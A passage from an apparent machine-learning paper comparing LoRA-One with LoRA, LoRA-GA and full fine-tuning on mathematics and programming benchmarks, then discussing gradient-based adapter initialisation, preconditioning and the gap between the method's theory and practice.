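| LoRA, r = 8 | 46.9 | 15.7 |
| LoRA-GA, r = 8 | 53.6 | 20.5 |
| LoRA-One, r = 8 | 53.8 | 21.0 |
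| LoRA-GA, r = 128 | 55.1 | 23.1 |
| LoRA-One, r = 128 | 58.1 | 26.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 59.4 | 35.3 |

At r = 8, LoRA-One improves on LoRA by 6.9 points in mathematics and 5.4 in programming. Its lead over LoRA-GA is small compared with the variation across the three runs of each method. The evidence is therefore stronger for starting from the first gradient than for this particular choice of singular vectors. At r = 128, LoRA-One has a clearer lead, but its preconditioning may be part of the reason. On CoLA and MRPC, removing the preconditioning made little difference at r = 8, but it lowered the MRPC score from 88.4% to 87.3% at r = 128.

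The algorithm also departs from the theorem. For numerical stability, it uses the singular vectors without the singular values. It then subtracts the initial AB from W, so the model's outputs at the start of training are exactly those of the pretrained model. The theorem treats AB as an estimate of the missing correction Δ, but the experiments with adapters test only whether the gradient gives a good subspace in which to search for Δ. *GiVA*, another fine-tuning method, similarly derives fixed bases from the first gradient and trains only the vectors that scale them.

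Algorithm 1 replaces random weights, whereas LoRA-One keeps the pretrained weights and uses the gradient only to choose where training should change them. LoRA-One's proofs cover one layer with isotropic inputs, but a language model has many layers whose inputs have a very low stable rank. With a general covariance Σ, G tends to ΣΔ, so its input-side singular vectors tilt towards high-variance directions, as β does. LoRA-One's preconditioning does not correct this tilt because it uses only the adapter matrices, not the input covariance.
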